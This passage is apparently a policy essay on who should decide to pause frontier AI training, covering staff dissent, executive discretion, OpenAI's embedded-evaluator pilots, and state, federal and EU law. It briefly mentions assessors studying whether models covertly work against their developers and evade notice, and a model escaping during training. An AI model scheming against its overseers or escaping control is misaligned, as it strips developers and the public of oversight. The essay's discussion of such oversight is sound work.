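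Investors may not punish a pause. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, though investors may have been reacting more to Claude's abilities than to the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping the company to replace outside software, and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

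Individual cases are weak evidence of whether owning shares keeps staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both put shares at risk when they resigned, so money doesn't silence everybody. But people who kept quiet to protect their shares don't appear in the news. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" before the listing, but this is weak evidence too, because the statement contained no request to their employer.

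Anthropic's listing offers a better test of whether limits on selling shares discourage staff from dissenting. The limits on most existing shares can last until 18 May 2027. If they do discourage dissent, open objections and resignations over safety should rise after that date, though new share grants could hide some of the effect. A board could get a clearer answer by surveying staff anonymously and comparing those with a lot of unvested stock to those with little. It should also look closely at any launch just before a share sale.

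### The case for letting executives decide

Careful researchers can still be wrong. If two of every 100 training runs are dangerous, and staff object to 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones, they will object to about 12 runs, of which fewer than two are dangerous. An executive who overruled every objection would be right in about 84% of cases. Stopping all 12 runs could still be the better policy if one disaster would do much more harm than ten unnecessary delays. But somebody has to weigh those harms against each other, and a researcher who sees only one run is poorly placed to do it.

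Each added veto also makes it more likely that a safe run will be blocked. If each person with a veto has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run, three of them will block 14% of safe runs and ten will block 40%. When ten people have vetoes, it is also hard to hold any of them responsible for a useful medical tool that never appeared. Directors know whom to question or dismiss when one executive decides.

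The chief executive may also know things that staff don't, such as how far behind a rival is or what a government has said privately. If a careful company stops for a year and a careless one takes the lead, the people who wanted the pause may end up less safe. Amodei adds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly built ones, so a delay can itself reduce safety.

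Executives have also used their discretion to pause. In 2026, only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a framework rule, and companies chose most of the year's other pauses without one. A company that only followed its written rules would probably have paused less.

This is a good case for letting executives make most decisions, but not for letting them control what the board hears or rewrite the standard others judge them by. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In November he wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution", in a passage that thezvi quotes.

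### Telling a justified decision from an evasion

An executive who overrules an objection for good reasons will usually leave different evidence from one who is avoiding it:

| Evidence | Suggests a justified decision | Suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the written reason | Before the run or launch | After a leak or an incident |
| What the board received | The objection in the researcher's own words, with the data | Management's summary |
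| Answer to the objection | A new test, an added safeguard or a flaw in the evidence | The launch schedule |
| Treatment of the objector | Same job and same access to the model | A transfer, less computing power or dismissal |
| What would reverse the decision | A result that the executive named in advance | Nothing specific |

By these signs, OpenAI executives' reported reply to the two employees who had warned about monitoring looks worse than Anthropic's change to its pause pledge, for which Anthropic published detailed reasons. However, the full exchange at OpenAI isn't public, and OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

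A single decision doesn't prove much about an executive's judgement, because the outcome depends partly on luck. Directors would learn more from a record of every serious objection that management overruled, with the executive's estimate of the chance of an incident. If he overrules 30 objections and puts the chance at 1% each time, three or more incidents would occur only about 0.3% of the time, assuming his estimates are right and the risks are independent. A board that saw three would therefore have good reason to stop relying on his judgement.

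## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

A board can keep a record of overruled objections only if it hears about them, and executives control much of what it hears. An outside evaluator can give directors a second account. If a researcher thinks an RL run is dangerous and her managers disagree, an evaluator who has seen the same test results and shares her view makes it harder for them to treat her as one anxious employee. The evaluator may be able to publish, while the researcher could lose her job for doing so. The chief executive also can't fire someone who works for another organisation.

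The chief executive can usually end the evaluator's contract or choose not to renew it, so a lot depends on what the contract guarantees and whether any law backs those guarantees.

### Two promises of employee-like access

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access". Under Amodei's plan, they would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this.

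Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have more power than the evaluators embedded in AI companies. American bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Embedded evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them and can't order it to do anything. Legal power also doesn't help much if officials are timid about using it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

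Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR used one such placement to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research had become. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks neither company has fully given evaluators employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

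| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run that its own tests may have missed | Unclear | Saved copies of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
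| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, past transcripts and safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

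OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters more in a dispute over a pause, because the model in a disputed training run is nearly always internal, and Transluce couldn't publish results about it until OpenAI released it.

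However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement for an employee who wants a model held back, because the committee can halt a release and will have evidence that management hasn't summarised. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

Apollo's terms deal more with what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes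 Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the pilot. Those explanations are worth reading first in Apollo's reports, since they may show where OpenAI was least willing to help.

Goodfire's work looks more like contracting than inspection because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible future sale gives Goodfire a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, though turning down that much money is some evidence of independence.

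### How far the access falls short

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. METR had proposed in October that an evaluator should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had outlined. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR's proposal and the footnote are on the record.)

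Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A researcher whose managers have ignored her therefore can't privately ask an assessor whether her evidence is sound. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

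A company that chooses which employees an evaluator interviews can make a serious problem very hard to find. Suppose five of 100 researchers have seen an alarming result, and the evaluator can interview 20 people. If the evaluator picks them at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is 68%. With 50 interviews, it is 97%. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all five, and the evaluator may never find out.

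The assignments also leave out the first job on Amodei's list. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could spend four months studying deception in models without learning whether the head of safety had objected to a run. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access weeks after Altman's promise. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms are consistent with his account.

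OpenAI has good reasons to be careful. Each additional person with access to a model's weights or training code could leak them, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. The new agreements are also a large improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that its three outside researchers spent six days on site, or 18 person-days at most. Six people working full-time for four months would spend about 500 person-days. The earlier team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

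Altman promised ongoing access, and OpenAI has so far agreed to pilots. Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027. If the follow-up covers release decisions and lets the evaluators choose whom to interview, the November terms will look like a reasonable first step.

### The White House accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed that accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

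An outside auditor who reported to a board committee could do some of the internal audit work that the companies' safety frameworks leave out. Reporting to the board rather than to management would matter a lot. At a listed American company, the law makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing the financial auditor, so that the chief executive can't choose a lenient one. If management hired an AI auditor, set the scope of its work and decided whether to renew its contract, the auditor would have much less freedom to report bad news.

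The accord has no legal force, however. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and Trump described it only as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Amodei welcomed it but argued that if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, the public will be at risk, InfoCom reports. The accord may also give companies a weaker standard to cite. thezvi thinks OpenAI's pilots plausibly satisfy it, but worries that by citing it instead of Altman's stronger September pledge, OpenAI is retreating from that pledge.

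### What binding law can stop

US state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it assesses dangers, uses outside assessors and makes sure that staff follow the framework. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

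But California can't order the company to stop. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the next year total about $70 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The shorter deadline is an improvement because an outsider who learns of a failure within three days might still influence the same training run.

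Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the other two as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. In a policy framework published alongside the essay in June, Anthropic wrote that a government power to block dangerous deployments would go beyond current law.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it, and it can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever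 is higher.

The Act's code of practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for oversight at board level and give someone, such as a head of internal audit, the job of checking that the company's risk management works. This role is close to the third line of defence that Schuett recommended.

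| Law | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Disclosure, and keeping to a published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | No | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, within the EU | Testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents |
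| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Only if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Only if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Board oversight, assigned responsibilities and internal checks |

The European Commission can't shut down a training run in California. It could make the run less worthwhile by keeping the resulting model out of the European market, but that wouldn't help much if the model escapes during training or the company uses it only internally.

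Even without a law written for the purpose, the US government has restricted access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, and cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. An employee with evidence of danger can't rely on such action, because there is no published standard she could show the company had failed to meet.

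### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026, around the time OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on these claims. ITPro does not report what remedy Bonta wants or how OpenAI has responded.

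The figure of 80 depends on what Bonta counts as an incident. If he includes attempts that OpenAI's safeguards blocked, a company that records every attempt would look worse than one that records almost nothing. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably dispute the count. The claim about culture is harder to prove, but it resembles what several former employees have said publicly. The two employees' ignored warning about monitoring would be obvious evidence for it.

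The remedy will determine whether the case affects future pauses. A fine would punish past conduct and leave the same people in charge of the next run. A court order could do more, for example by requiring OpenAI to accept an independent monitor or to give its safety committee certain information before a run begins. Bonta could also rely on the undertakings OpenAI gave him in 2025.

The case could be useful even if California loses. Musk's lawsuit failed, but it produced sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal that OpenAI's own review had never made public. If this case gets as far, executives may have to explain under oath who ordered the 2026 pauses and who opposed them. However, staff may also respond to the case by putting less in writing. If a manager asks a researcher to raise a concern by phone instead of email, she should probably send the email anyway.

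### Government power over training

Amodei wants the government to have the power that no American law now gives it. In June he took aviation as his model and proposed that it should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. On 30 November he extended this to training and internal deployment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

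- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process.
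- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Amodei also proposed blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules.

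For an employee who wants to stop a run, the first provision could matter as much as the power to block. If the law required a risk assessment before the run, leaving her test results out of it could become a violation, and she would find it easier to claim whistleblower protection. She would also be able to send the results to an official who could act on them.

The government could misuse a power to block training, for instance to punish a company that had angered the president. In June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and in November he proposed a process that avoids secret judgement calls. The Commerce Department's intervention against Anthropic shows that officials already have an informal way to stop companies from offering a model. A good statute would restrict how officials use such power and extend it to training.

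Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. In his group's modelling, a 60- to 90-day waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if it applied throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. He estimates that the company's six-week pretraining delay will gain only two or three days.

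Lifland calls these figures very uncertain and the assumption about every improvement generous. The assumption is generous because Amodei's rule applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of slightly better models internally and argue that none of them qualified. Congress could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the best one that had already completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up.

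### Regulatory capture and calls for a ban

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge that the November plan amounts to regulatory capture. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that big companies can absorb, especially when they sell a single family of models, and that the approach can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His comments appear in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

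Amodei's best reply to Sacks's complaint about small companies is the set of thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June. The proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that adapts a model for hospitals would have nothing to file. If Congress kept these thresholds, the complaint would mostly fail. It would still have some force for a well-funded competitor that had just passed them, because that company would have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic with far fewer customers.

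Ya Libnan also notes the opposite worry, long held by safety advocates, that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. High thresholds protect start-ups from paperwork but also exempt these models. That seems acceptable for a law about frontier training runs, as long as people don't treat it as a complete AI safety law.

In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself. He also pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it, which raises a question about Anthropic's motives. The November proposals address part of this, because they would let officials overrule Amodei too, but they don't settle who would staff and license the evaluators. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency. Demis Hassabis has suggested an industry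 body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, an idea Altman and Musk praised. An agency would be harder for the companies to control, but it would have to compete with their salaries for people who understand frontier training.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He doubts that an extra year or two would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe, and America's lead over China doesn't allow much more than that.

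The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that safety legislation has become more likely since Democrats won large victories in the midterm elections. But Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December, a month before Anthropic plans to begin its delayed training run.
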